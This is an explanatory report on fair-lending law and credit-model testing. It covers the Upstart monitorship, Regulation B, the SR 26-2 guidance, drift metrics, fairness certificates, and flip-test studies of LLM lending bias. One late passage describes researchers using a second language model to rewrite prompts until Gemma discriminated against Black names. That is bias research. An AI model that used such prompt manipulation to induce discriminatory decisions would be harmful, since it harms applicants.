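The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model was right about every applicant, but the monitor knew that it overpredicted defaults. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, so its extra error seems to have come from predicting early repayment. Upstart would have gained from either candidate because it earns a fee on each loan, while its partner banks and investors would have received lower returns. Upstart replied that its business depends on those partners, who supply the money because its predictions are accurate.

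### Two ways to compare the same models

Any measure of accuracy depends partly on which borrowers are in the test data. The monitor estimated that chance would typically move the average error of Upstart's model by about 10 points. The monitor reasoned that if Upstart was willing to use a model despite that uncertainty, it could not reasonably reject an alternative whose error was within 10 points of that model's. Upstart instead ran both models on the same borrowers and tested whether one was reliably more accurate.

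The two tests can disagree about the invented lender's models. If the lender tests its current model on 5,640 past loans, of which 282 defaulted, the standard error of its AUC is about 0.017. The alternative's AUC is 0.01 lower, so the alternative would pass the monitor's test. But when both models score the same borrowers, much of the random variation affects both AUCs equally and cancels out in the difference between them. If the standard error of that difference is 0.004, a difference of 0.01 is very unlikely to be chance, and the alternative fails Upstart's test.

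Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model predicts more accurately. But with enough data it will detect a loss of accuracy too small to matter, and the monitor warned that lenders using such a standard would rarely if ever adopt an alternative. The monitor's method has the opposite flaw, because a lender with less test data has a wider range of uncertainty and would have to accept a larger loss. Neither test measures how much money the difference would cost, which would be more useful to a court.

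The monitor also tried to check whether small differences between models last. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets. This only weakly supports the monitor's position, because the monitor had used later data to decide which variables to remove from the alternative.

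Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally asked it to adopt Model 2. The company accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger. But it rejected the monitor's standard for acceptable accuracy, and they had not resolved that disagreement when the project ended in March 2024, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

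Upstart developed its own search method, based on adversarial debiasing. It planned to use the method only when a ratio fell below 0.80, or when a ratio was below 0.90 and the model also overpredicted a group's defaults. Otherwise it would use a more traditional search, citing operating costs. The monitor thought that if the new method worked, Upstart should use it whenever a ratio was below 0.90. The monitor did not check Upstart's claims about how well the method works.

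### Is there a duty to search?

Black and colleagues argue that the law should require lenders to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. They think it makes little sense to call a model justified if the lender could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The lender is also in the best position to search, because it has the data and trains the models, whereas a refused applicant can get access to them only through a lawsuit. Some regulators took a similar view under President Biden. In 2023 the CFPB's fair-lending director, Patrice Ficklin, described rigorous searches as "a critical component of fair lending compliance management". In 2020 the CFPB had required Upstart to research less discriminatory alternatives in return for a letter saying that the agency did not plan to take enforcement action.

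Opponents doubt that the gains are real and worry that the search would never end, since one more model might always be better. Hays and colleagues partly answer the second concern, at least for retraining. The first is harder to dismiss because most of the good results come from small public datasets, and the monitor at Upstart found that some loss of accuracy was common when a lender reduced a disparity.

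Federal law also complicates the argument for a duty to search, because the applicant in an FHA case has to prove that an alternative exists, and a general duty would shift much of that work to the lender. HUD has changed its position on how much added cost the lender must accept. Its 2020 rule, which a court blocked before it took effect, excluded alternatives with "materially greater costs". In 2023 HUD wrote that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

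A mortgage lender has no explicit federal duty to search for a less discriminatory model but takes a legal risk if it doesn't. In New Jersey, lenders in housing finance have this duty in practice because the burden of proof is on them. For car loans and credit cards, Regulation B no longer gives lenders any reason to search, so the main legal pressure comes from state law.

### Does training with race data break the law?

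The legal risk of using data or estimates on race grows with how directly they shape the model. If the lender sets a lower cutoff for Black applicants, it commits disparate treatment. Choosing among finished models by their adverse impact ratios is much safer. Penalizing the gap between racial groups during training is in between, because race influences every weight in the model even though the lender never uses an applicant's race to score them. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) lists whether such techniques are permissible among the questions regulators should clarify.

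The case against these techniques is that the lender chose the weights because of their effect on racial groups, which is close to the Supreme Court's definition of discriminatory intent. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. A white applicant whom the invented lender would approve under its current model but refuse under the alternative could make a similar complaint. The CFPB's new wording adds to the risk because it covers proxies designed to help a group as well as those designed to harm one.

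Defenders reply that the finished model treats two applicants with the same file the same way, whatever their race. They can also cite *Ricci*, where the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. New Haven's candidates had already studied for and taken the exam, whereas loan applicants have no claim to be scored by a particular model. When the Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the FHA in 2015, it added that awareness of race does not by itself make a race-neutral remedy unlawful.

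The defenders have the better argument when a lender compares several adequate models and picks the one with the smallest gap, especially for mortgages, where disparate-impact law gives the lender a reason to do so. Their argument is weaker when a lender gives up substantial accuracy to reach a target ratio, because race then looks like the reason for the decision. It is weaker still for a credit-card lender, which can no longer cite the effects test to justify changing the model.

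## Which rules ask for a robust credit model, and how is robustness tested?

Regulation B no longer gives a credit-card lender a reason to look for a less discriminatory model, but it still requires a statistically sound model if the lender uses age to score applicants. Most other US demands for robust models have come from bank regulators, who sharply cut back their guidance in April 2026. The EU's AI Act requires credit-scoring systems to be robust, but this requirement has not taken effect yet.

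### What a lender must show before it scores age

Under Regulation B, a scoring system may use age as a variable only if it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB's text sets four conditions:

- The lender must derive the system from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within "a reasonable preceding period of time". It can't assign points by intuition or rely on very old records.
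- The system must serve to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts and operating costs.
- The lender must develop and validate the system by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary to keep its predictive ability.

The robustness requirement comes from the lender's duty to revalidate its scoring system. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, sets no interval and requires only that the lender revalidate often enough to meet professional standards. It suggests comparing delinquency rates across score bands, and comparing recent applicants with those used to validate the system.

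A lender may buy a system or build one from several lenders' pooled records, but it must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. If the system fails, Regulation B no longer treats it as sound for that lender, even if it works well elsewhere, and classes it as "judgmental". A judgmental system can't score age. It can use age only to interpret other information about an individual applicant, such as a short employment record that reflects a recent graduation. So a lender that scores age and lets its model become outdated could break discrimination law without changing the model.

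Even a sound scoring system may not penalize older people. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as the most favored younger group. If that group is people aged 40 to 61 and they get 20 points, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least 20, whatever the repayment data show. A lender that uses one scorecard for applicants in their twenties and another for everyone else is not treated as scoring age, but a lender that uses a separate card for a narrow band of older applicants is.

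None of this applies to a model that leaves age out, as the trade site BankersOnline points out in *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*. But in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told national banks to demonstrate that any statistical scoring model was valid as Regulation B defines it, and did not limit this to models that scored age. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that bulletin in April.

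### The April 2026 guidance

The bulletin was withdrawn as part of a larger change. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, SR 11-7, with a much shorter text, SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps three parts of validation. Reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, as it often is in machine learning, they may instead compare the model with others or use tools that help interpret it. In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with what borrowers did. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model worse. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner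 if it restricts the model or monitors it more closely.

| | 2011 guidance | SR 26-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks it mainly concerns | Over $1 billion in assets, in the FDIC's version | Over $30 billion |
| Model risk | "Adverse consequences" of wrong or misused models | "Adverse financial consequences" associated with models |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Tests it names | Sensitivity analysis, extreme inputs, stress tests, back-testing | Out-of-sample and out-of-time tests, back-testing |

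The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for testing to show that a model was "accurate, robust, and stable". The revised guidance, SR 26-2, does not use the word "robust". According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also dropped their advice on analyzing manual overrides, the kind of decision at issue in the Earnest case, and put less weight on keeping validators organizationally separate from developers.

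The definition of a model is also narrower, now covering only "complex" quantitative methods and leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The invented lender's logistic formula probably still qualifies because the lender estimated its weights statistically. The definition probably excludes the lender's old rule against applicants with less than three years of credit history, although that rule excluded a quarter of group B.

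SR 26-2 states that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its mortgage model on later borrowers therefore can't criticize the bank just for departing from the guidance. Banks still have reason to run tests that protect them from losses, so the change matters most for tests that benefit others.

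The agencies also excluded generative AI (systems that produce text and other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". A decision-tree model like XGBoost is still covered, but an AI agent that reads an applicant's documents and decides on the loan is not, so the bank has to choose suitable controls itself.

A separate framework from the OCC (2026) guides examiners on banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions, and has sections on monitoring and testing. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the state agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

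### Does harm to borrowers count as model risk?

The new definition doesn't specify whose finances it means, and an overcharged borrower does suffer a financial consequence. But the harms that SR 26-2 lists are financial loss, errors in financial statements, and flawed financial and risk-management decisions, all of which fall on the bank. The definition therefore seems to count harm to borrowers only when it also harms the bank.

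The invented lender overcharges women with short credit histories by nearly two percentage points, or about $190 a year on a $10,000 loan. It still breaks even because it undercharges men with similar histories, so it has no loss to report unless a competitor with better data wins the women's business.

The 2011 wording was broader but did not focus on borrowers either. Its examples were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Harm to customers could count if it damaged the bank's reputation, but in June 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would stop considering reputational risk in bank examinations.

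Legal costs are the main remaining reason to treat a disparity in a credit model as model risk. A mortgage lender can still lose a disparate-impact suit under the FHA, so a disparity in its model is a financial risk to the bank. The CFPB's rule has reduced that risk for credit-card lenders, which gives them less reason to treat a disparity as model risk. SR 26-2 does not mention fair lending, whereas the OCC's 1997 bulletin discussed validation, disparate treatment and disparate impact together.

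### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include most consumer credit-scoring systems, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the accompanying instructions, so a lender that buys a model should learn its AUC or an equivalent.

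The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, such as a wrong entry in a credit file. The act mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this. It also requires protection against attackers who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the model.

A further provision covers systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. A credit model that learned continuously from the loans it approved would have this problem, because it would never see whether refused applicants would have repaid. It is less clear whether the provision covers a lender that refits its model once a year and checks it before release.

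Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy or robustness, although IBM's comparison of the act with SR 26-2 describes it as including them. The provider has to decide what level is appropriate and defend it, at least until the EU's technical standards are ready. The American guidance leaves the same decision to the bank. The main difference is that a provider that falls short in the EU will be breaking the law.

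### Testing on later borrowers

An out-of-time test checks whether a model still works when its population changes. The lender splits past loans by date, fits the model to the earlier ones and scores the later ones. A random split is easier to pass because the training and test borrowers come from the same months and face the same economic conditions. It can also leak information from the test period into training. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) notes this risk in earlier research on lending data.

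The Nykredit and car-loan models lost only a little of their ranking ability on later borrowers, which fits the OCC's 1997 observation that most scoring models tolerate market changes reasonably well. But the Nykredit test period did not include a deep recession, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in one.

A model can lose little ranking ability yet no longer be calibrated. In an example from the OCC, a score of 200 originally corresponded to 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later to only 30.

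Suppose the odds of repayment halve for all of the invented lender's borrowers. Someone with an estimated risk of 10% has estimated odds of nine to one in favor of repaying. The true odds are now 4.5 to one, a risk of 18%. The lender would charge this borrower 10% interest but would need 16% to break even.

In this case, adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to everyone's z doubles the estimated odds of default and makes the model accurate again. If the model has also become worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones, adding a constant won't fix that, and the lender needs new weights or new data. The OCC estimated that developing and validating a new model could take 12 to 24 months. In the meantime, a bank could raise its cutoff, narrow its lending criteria, or do nothing if it was reasonably sure the shift was temporary.

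*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares several ways to maintain a model, including leaving it unchanged and recalibrating it every year on the previous year's borrowers. Besides accuracy, it measures volatility, which it defines as the average absolute yearly change in AUC plus the average absolute yearly change in calibration error. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates. If AUC goes from 0.75 to 0.73 to 0.74 and calibration error goes from 0.01 to 0.03 to 0.02, the changes total 0.04 in the first year and 0.02 in the second, so volatility is 0.03.

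Yearly recalibration can make a model less accurate when a shock is brief. If defaults jump from 4% to 8% for one year and then return to 4%, a model recalibrated on the previous year predicts 4% in the bad year and 8% in the year after, so it is wrong in both. A model that is not recalibrated keeps predicting 4% and is wrong only in the bad year.

### The population stability index

Out-of-time tests need repayment records, which take a long time to arrive. The OCC reckoned that an approved borrower's creditworthiness might not become clear for 18 to 24 months. Lenders therefore also watch the applicants themselves, usually with the population stability index (PSI). They divide scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band when they built the model (e) with the share now (a):

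PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the invented lender compares its original applicants with this year's.

| Estimated default risk | Share when built | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3% | 12% | 8% | 0.0162 |
| 3% to 6% | 22% | 18% | 0.0080 |
| 6% to 10% | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| 10% to 15% | 26% | 29% | 0.0033 |
| Over 15% | 18% | 23% | 0.0123 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0398 |

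By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means the population is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), for example, used 0.25 as its threshold for meaningful drift. The invented lender's PSI is only 0.04, yet its approval rate has fallen from 56% to 48% because several small shifts moved people across the 10% cutoff. PSI doesn't give extra weight to changes at the cutoff, so a lender should also track its approval rate.

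Lenders also calculate PSI for individual variables. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2007–2016 with later ones. From 2017 to 2018, PSI rose from 0.10 to 0.33 for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using and from 0.07 to 0.15 for the interest rate, while it stayed at or below 0.01 for annual income. The lender sets the interest rate, so that change may reflect its pricing more than any change in its borrowers. *CredWise* cautions that drift in the inputs does not show that a model has become worse.

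The thresholds are also crude because one small band can dominate the total, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) explains. A band that grows from 0.5% to 8% of applicants adds 0.21 to the index, while one that grows by the same 7.5 points from 20% to 27.5% adds only 0.02. The paper gives a standard error for PSI, so a lender can test whether a shift is larger than chance would produce.

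Checking variables one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. Adversarial validation instead trains a second model to tell old applicants from new ones. An AUC near 0.5 suggests the two populations are similar, while an AUC of 0.8 shows that they differ, even if every variable has a low PSI.

### Different borrowers, or borrowers who behave differently

A model can stop working even when its PSI is zero. In a recession, people with the same income, debts and credit history may default twice as often as before. Their scores don't change, so the PSI, which is based on scores, doesn't detect the increase. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as the blind spot of monitoring scores. Researchers call a change in how borrowers' characteristics relate to default "concept drift", and a change in the mix of borrowers "covariate shift".

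The opposite mistake is to blame the model for a change in the mix of borrowers. Suppose a model correctly estimates default risks of 2%, 10% and 30% for three groups of 1,000 borrowers each. Its KS is 0.44. If the lender stops lending to the riskiest group, KS falls to 0.35 because the extreme cases, which are the easiest to separate, are gone. Every estimate for the remaining 2,000 borrowers is still correct.

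To find out which has happened, the lender can reweight its old borrowers to match the new mix and recalculate KS. If the reweighted figure is also 0.35, the mix explains the whole decline and rebuilding the model would waste money. If it is 0.42, most of the decline comes from something else, probably a change in how borrower characteristics relate to default. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a sequence of checks for diagnosing such declines.

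A change in the mix of borrowers can cause unexpected losses even when the model is right. The OCC described banks whose credit offers produced losses far above forecast because too many of the people who accepted had low scores. Borrowers in each score band still performed much as predicted.

### Stress scenarios

The 2011 guidance, as given in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), asked banks to test models under conditions "outside the range of ordinary expectations". It also warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, when the data contain few examples of trouble.

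One way to test robustness is to change the model's inputs. Suppose the applicant with an 8.3% risk takes a 20% pay cut. Her debt payments rise from 35% of income to 43.75%, and her estimated risk rises to 9.8%. If she also misses another payment, her estimated risk reaches 16.5%, which is 0.8 points higher than it would be if the separate effects of the two changes were added together. The FDIC's text recommends changing several inputs together because this can expose unintended interactions.

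But this only shows how the formula responds. If many people lose their jobs, the true risk at each score also rises, and the invented formula doesn't include employment. The lender can account for that added risk by assuming a higher default rate. Its 5,640 one-year loans earned $1,692,000 when 5% of borrowers defaulted. They would earn about $170,000 at a 9.5% default rate and lose money above 10%.

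The best source for such assumptions is data from a real downturn. A lender that opened in 2015 has no records of its own from the 2008–2009 recession and would have to buy older data from a credit bureau. In 1997 the OCC was already worried about small-business models that banks had developed in prosperous years, and it told them to retest the models when business conditions worsened.

### Missing and wrong inputs

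Lenders test how a model handles bad data by taking complete past applications, deleting or altering one field at a time, and counting how many decisions change. The value the system substitutes for missing data can matter as much as the formula. Suppose an applicant's length of credit history is missing. If the software fills in zero, her estimated risk is 13% and the lender refuses her, but if it fills in an average of 12 years, her estimated risk is 7.6% and she gets the loan.

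Extreme values need a separate check. If a clerk types 100 years of credit history instead of 10, the formula gives the applicant a risk of 0.1%, probably the best score the lender has ever seen. A simple limit on each field would catch this. Such typos affect decision trees less because the trees treat every value beyond their last threshold alike. But a tree's estimate can jump when a value barely crosses a threshold. The FDIC's text treats unexpectedly large changes in output after small changes in input as a sign of an unstable model.

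### Constraints on the shape of a model

A lender can rule out some odd behavior during training instead of testing for it afterward. The usual example is a monotonic constraint, such as "more income never lowers the score". In logistic regression, the lender only has to check the sign of one weight. Flexible models need an explicit rule, and software such as XGBoost discards any tree split that would break it.

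Suppose that in the training data, 30 of 500 borrowers earning $50,000 to $60,000 defaulted, as did 35 of 500 earning $60,000 to $70,000. The difference of five defaults could easily be due to chance, but an unconstrained model might estimate that a raise from $58,000 to $62,000 increases risk from 6% to 7%. Under a constraint that a rise in income alone can't increase estimated risk, the model could give both groups 6.5%. The constraint also holds for every future applicant, which a good result on past data can't guarantee. It controls only the direction in which the estimate moves with income, so the estimate can still be inaccurate.

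A constraint that lets estimated risk move in only one direction does harm when the true pattern changes direction. For example, people who use none of their credit-card limit may be riskier than people who use a little, perhaps because some of the non-users have no recent repayment record. A rule that using more of the limit never lowers the estimated risk would force the model to rate the two groups as equally risky or rank them in the wrong order. The lender would then approve too many of the first group or overcharge the second, so it should test each constraint against repayment records before imposing it.

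## Does a robust model treat borrowers equally?

A model that overreacts to small changes in an application is bad for people whose files contain errors. It is also likely to treat two nearly identical applicants very differently, so robustness here also promotes equal treatment. But this kind of robustness is independent of the gap in approval rates between groups. The invented lender's formula reacts smoothly to every input and still approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. Robustness and equal treatment conflict when a lender makes its model more robust in a way that reduces accuracy more for one group than for another.

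### Similar applicants, similar results

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined fairness as treating similar people similarly, and wrote it as a bound:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for x. D measures how far apart the two applicants' probabilities are. The distance d measures how different the applicants are for the purpose of the decision.

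The bound, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Robustness researchers want much the same limit and calculate it the same way, but they compare an applicant with a slightly altered version of herself instead of with another person.

A cutoff breaks the bound because applicants with estimated risks of 9.9% and 10.1% are almost alike, but the lender approves only one of them. Prices are smoother, since their break-even interest rates differ by only 0.13 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues avoided the problem by making decisions partly random, so that similar people near the cutoff would have similar chances of a loan. However, a random denial would be hard to explain to the applicant.

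The bigger difficulty is choosing d. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization propose it. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, worked backward instead. They started from an existing model, derived the tightest d under which it satisfies the bound, and left people to judge whether that d is reasonable. For a model that adds up weighted variables, they proved that d is the difference in each variable times the size of its weight, added together. For the invented lender's z, this gives:

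d = 2 × (difference in debt share) + 0.6 × (difference in missed payments) + 0.05 × (difference in years of history)

Suppose a husband and wife have the same debts and the same missed payment, but their ten years of borrowing were all in his name. By this formula they are 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 apart. Their z values, −2.4 and −1.9, also differ by 0.5, so the bound holds, although the lender approves him and refuses her. If the couple are considered equally experienced, the distance between them is 0 and the same model violates the bound. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the model is fair to her, because the result depends on whether the two count as equally experienced.

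### A certificate for one applicant

The lender's 10% cutoff corresponds to z = −2.20. The applicant with an estimated risk of 8.3% has z = −2.40, which is 0.20 from the cutoff, so the lender will approve anyone less than 0.20 from her. That includes someone with a debt share of 44% instead of 35%, or seven years of credit history instead of ten, but not someone with a second missed payment, who is 0.6 away.

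*FairProof* (2024) turns this margin, which robustness researchers call a radius, into a fairness certificate for one person. The method computes the radius for each possible value of the protected characteristic, and the certificate is the smallest result. Suppose an unlawful version of the formula added 0.1 to z for women. The applicant would be 0.20 from the cutoff as a man and 0.10 as a woman, so her certificate would be 0.10. If the formula added 0.3, changing her recorded sex would change the decision, and she would get no certificate.

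This is easy for a scorecard and hard for a neural network, where the number of boundaries to check grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Researchers have found several ways to cut the work:

- *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) calculates limits on how differently a network can treat any two similar people, and applies this to two credit datasets.
- Wicker (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, handles networks several orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could.
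- *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds the guarantee into training. On the German credit data, it reports a provably fair network with an accuracy of 75.6%. Approving everyone in that dataset would be right 70% of the time, so the guarantee is for a fairly weak model.
- *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) deals with tree-based models such as XGBoost.

A lender can also make an existing model satisfy the bound. Yeom and Fredrikson ran a neural network on 100,000 slightly altered copies of each input and used the share of copies that got each decision. Other researchers had developed this method, called randomized smoothing, as a defense against attackers. The smoothed networks roughly matched or beat logistic regression on four datasets, none of which concerned credit.

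### What a flip test can show

A flip test changes only an applicant's protected characteristic, or a signal of it such as a name, and checks whether the result changes. In terms of the bound, it treats the distance between two applicants who differ only in that respect as 0.

A failed flip test is strong evidence of disparate treatment because only the applicant's group changed, but a pass is much less informative. The invented lender's formula has no variable for group, so flipping the group of all 10,000 applicants would change no decisions and leave the 18-point gap in place. The race-blind mortgage underwriting systems that Bhutta and colleagues studied would also pass, even though they approve minority applicants less often.

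Certificates have the same limit. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a lender that advertises a better loan to people with higher credit scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a protected group. Ninety of them have low scores, and so do 90 of the other 900. People with similar scores get the same offer, so the bound holds, but only 10% of the protected group gets the better offer, compared with 90% of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues proved that the bound guarantees similar outcomes for two groups only if the groups are already close together. They measure closeness by the earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other.

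*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) replaced the simple flip with a search for counterparts. It pairs each member of one group with a realistic member of the other, keeping the differences within pairs as small as possible overall. Suppose the invented lender does this for the 2,000 applicants in B, and 60% of their counterparts in A got loans. The lender finds 460 people in B whom it refused while approving their counterparts, and 100 whom it approved while refusing their counterparts. The difference of 360 is 18% of the applicants in B, which is the familiar gap of 18 percentage points.

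If the 460 people differ from their counterparts mainly in the length of their credit history, the lender knows which variable it may have to justify. Black and colleagues caution that these people are not necessarily victims of discrimination, since the difference may have a good business reason. The method can also find problems when there is no overall gap in approval rates. If 400 people flipped in each direction, the rates would be equal, but the lender might still be treating some subgroup of B badly.

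### Flip tests on language models

A scorecard does not use an applicant's name, but a large language model that processes a whole loan file takes in the name, the address and everything else. Mortgage lenders are already deploying AI agents, according to *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab that covers tasks such as matching payroll deposits to employers. The federal guidance on model risk does not cover such systems.

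Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer. They then repeated the experiment with subtler signals of race, and with added instructions.

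| What the prompt contained | Approval gap against Black applicants (percentage points) | Interest-rate gap (basis points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race label | 8.5 | 35 |
| Race label, plus an instruction to "use no bias" | About 0 | 14 |
| Race label, plus an instruction to comply with fair-lending law | About 2.5 | About 25 |
| A typically Black or white name, no label | 1.3 | 10 |
| The state's most or least Black city, no label | Not significant | 6 |

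The label "Black" lowered the chance of approval as much as a 120-point drop in credit score would have. The gaps in approval and interest rates were larger for weaker applications. For a borrower with a score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. On an average loan, that rate gap adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight recommended higher rates for Black applicants, and most recommended fewer approvals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for 74% of the applications labeled Black, but for nearly all of those labeled white. An applicant whose file produces no answer may have to wait longer, and an audit of approvals alone would not measure that delay.

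Differences in risk don't seem to justify the higher rates. In a sample of 1,000 loans with known repayment records, Black and white borrowers fell behind about equally often. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) reported in a later presentation that, after adjusting for credit quality, the model charged Black borrowers a premium of 43 basis points when the prompt included their race, and no significant premium when it had no information about their race.

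These results are good evidence that a language model can discriminate when its prompt contains race, but weaker evidence about lending in practice. Lenders have no reason to put race in the prompt, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect them to underwrite mortgages with off-the-shelf models. Tests using names and cities are more realistic, but the effects are much smaller and could partly reflect assumptions about wealth. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind today's.

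### Do newer models pass?

The evidence since then is mixed and depends heavily on how researchers signal race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications on Google's open model Gemma 3. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name. They found no gap in approvals, and got the same core results with two other open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

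In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same Llama model by changing applicants' neighborhoods instead of their names. They took 8,373 real applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and copied each one, moving the applicant to a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Llama refused significantly more of the originals than the copies in every state and for every group tested. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, it refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Two of the other three models also showed frequent gaps, while Mistral's model showed almost none.

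Part of this difference may come from the prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann included credit scores, but Agarwal and colleagues could not because the public mortgage data omits them. A model with less financial information may rely more on the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their gaps. They also tested only small open models, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones.

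Instructions worked far less reliably than in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment. Telling Llama to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to comply with ECOA widened its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. So a lender can't assume that an instruction that narrows the gap in one model will narrow it in another.

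Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspect that instructions mask bias without removing it. They gave five open models a description of a Black or white man with a given credit score walking into a bank. Mistral's model gave Black men higher interest rates at scores below 600, where the gap was largest. Yet it was also more inclined to approve Black men than white men at those scores, so the result of a flip test can depend on which question the tester asks. Cook and Kazinnik then adjusted the models' internal activity, rather than the prompt, to counteract the influence of race, which reduced the gaps by a third on average.

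Tripathy and Buckmann found that names made no difference to Gemma's approvals, but the model's internal activity for Black and white names diverged increasingly from layer to layer. When they amplified this difference in the middle layers, nearly all the affected decisions reversed, in one direction much more than the other. They also used a second language model to rewrite the prompt, without ever asking for biased results, until Gemma discriminated against Black names. A lender that changes its prompt after its model passes a flip test therefore needs to run the test again.

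Studies outside lending suggest that newer models are often closer to parity, though some still favor one group or another. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which used 24,024 pairs of résumés per model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 favored Black applicants by about 1 percentage point. In *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026), three models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, showed no gender gaps under any prompt, while GPT-5 and two others showed gaps under some prompts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) concludes that an audit's design can matter about as much as the bias it measures. The most useful flip test for a lender therefore uses the lender's own prompts and the kind of application it receives.

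### Fair at launch, unfair after a recession

Even a model that passes every test at launch may not stay fair. Suppose the invented lender adopts its alternative model, which approves 59% of A and 48% of B. The adverse impact ratio is 0.81, just above the lender's warning level of 0.80. Scores in each group follow a bell curve, and a recession lowers everyone's score by half a standard deviation. The lender now approves 39% of A and 29% of B, so the ratio drops to 0.74, even though the model hasn't changed and a flip test would still find nothing.

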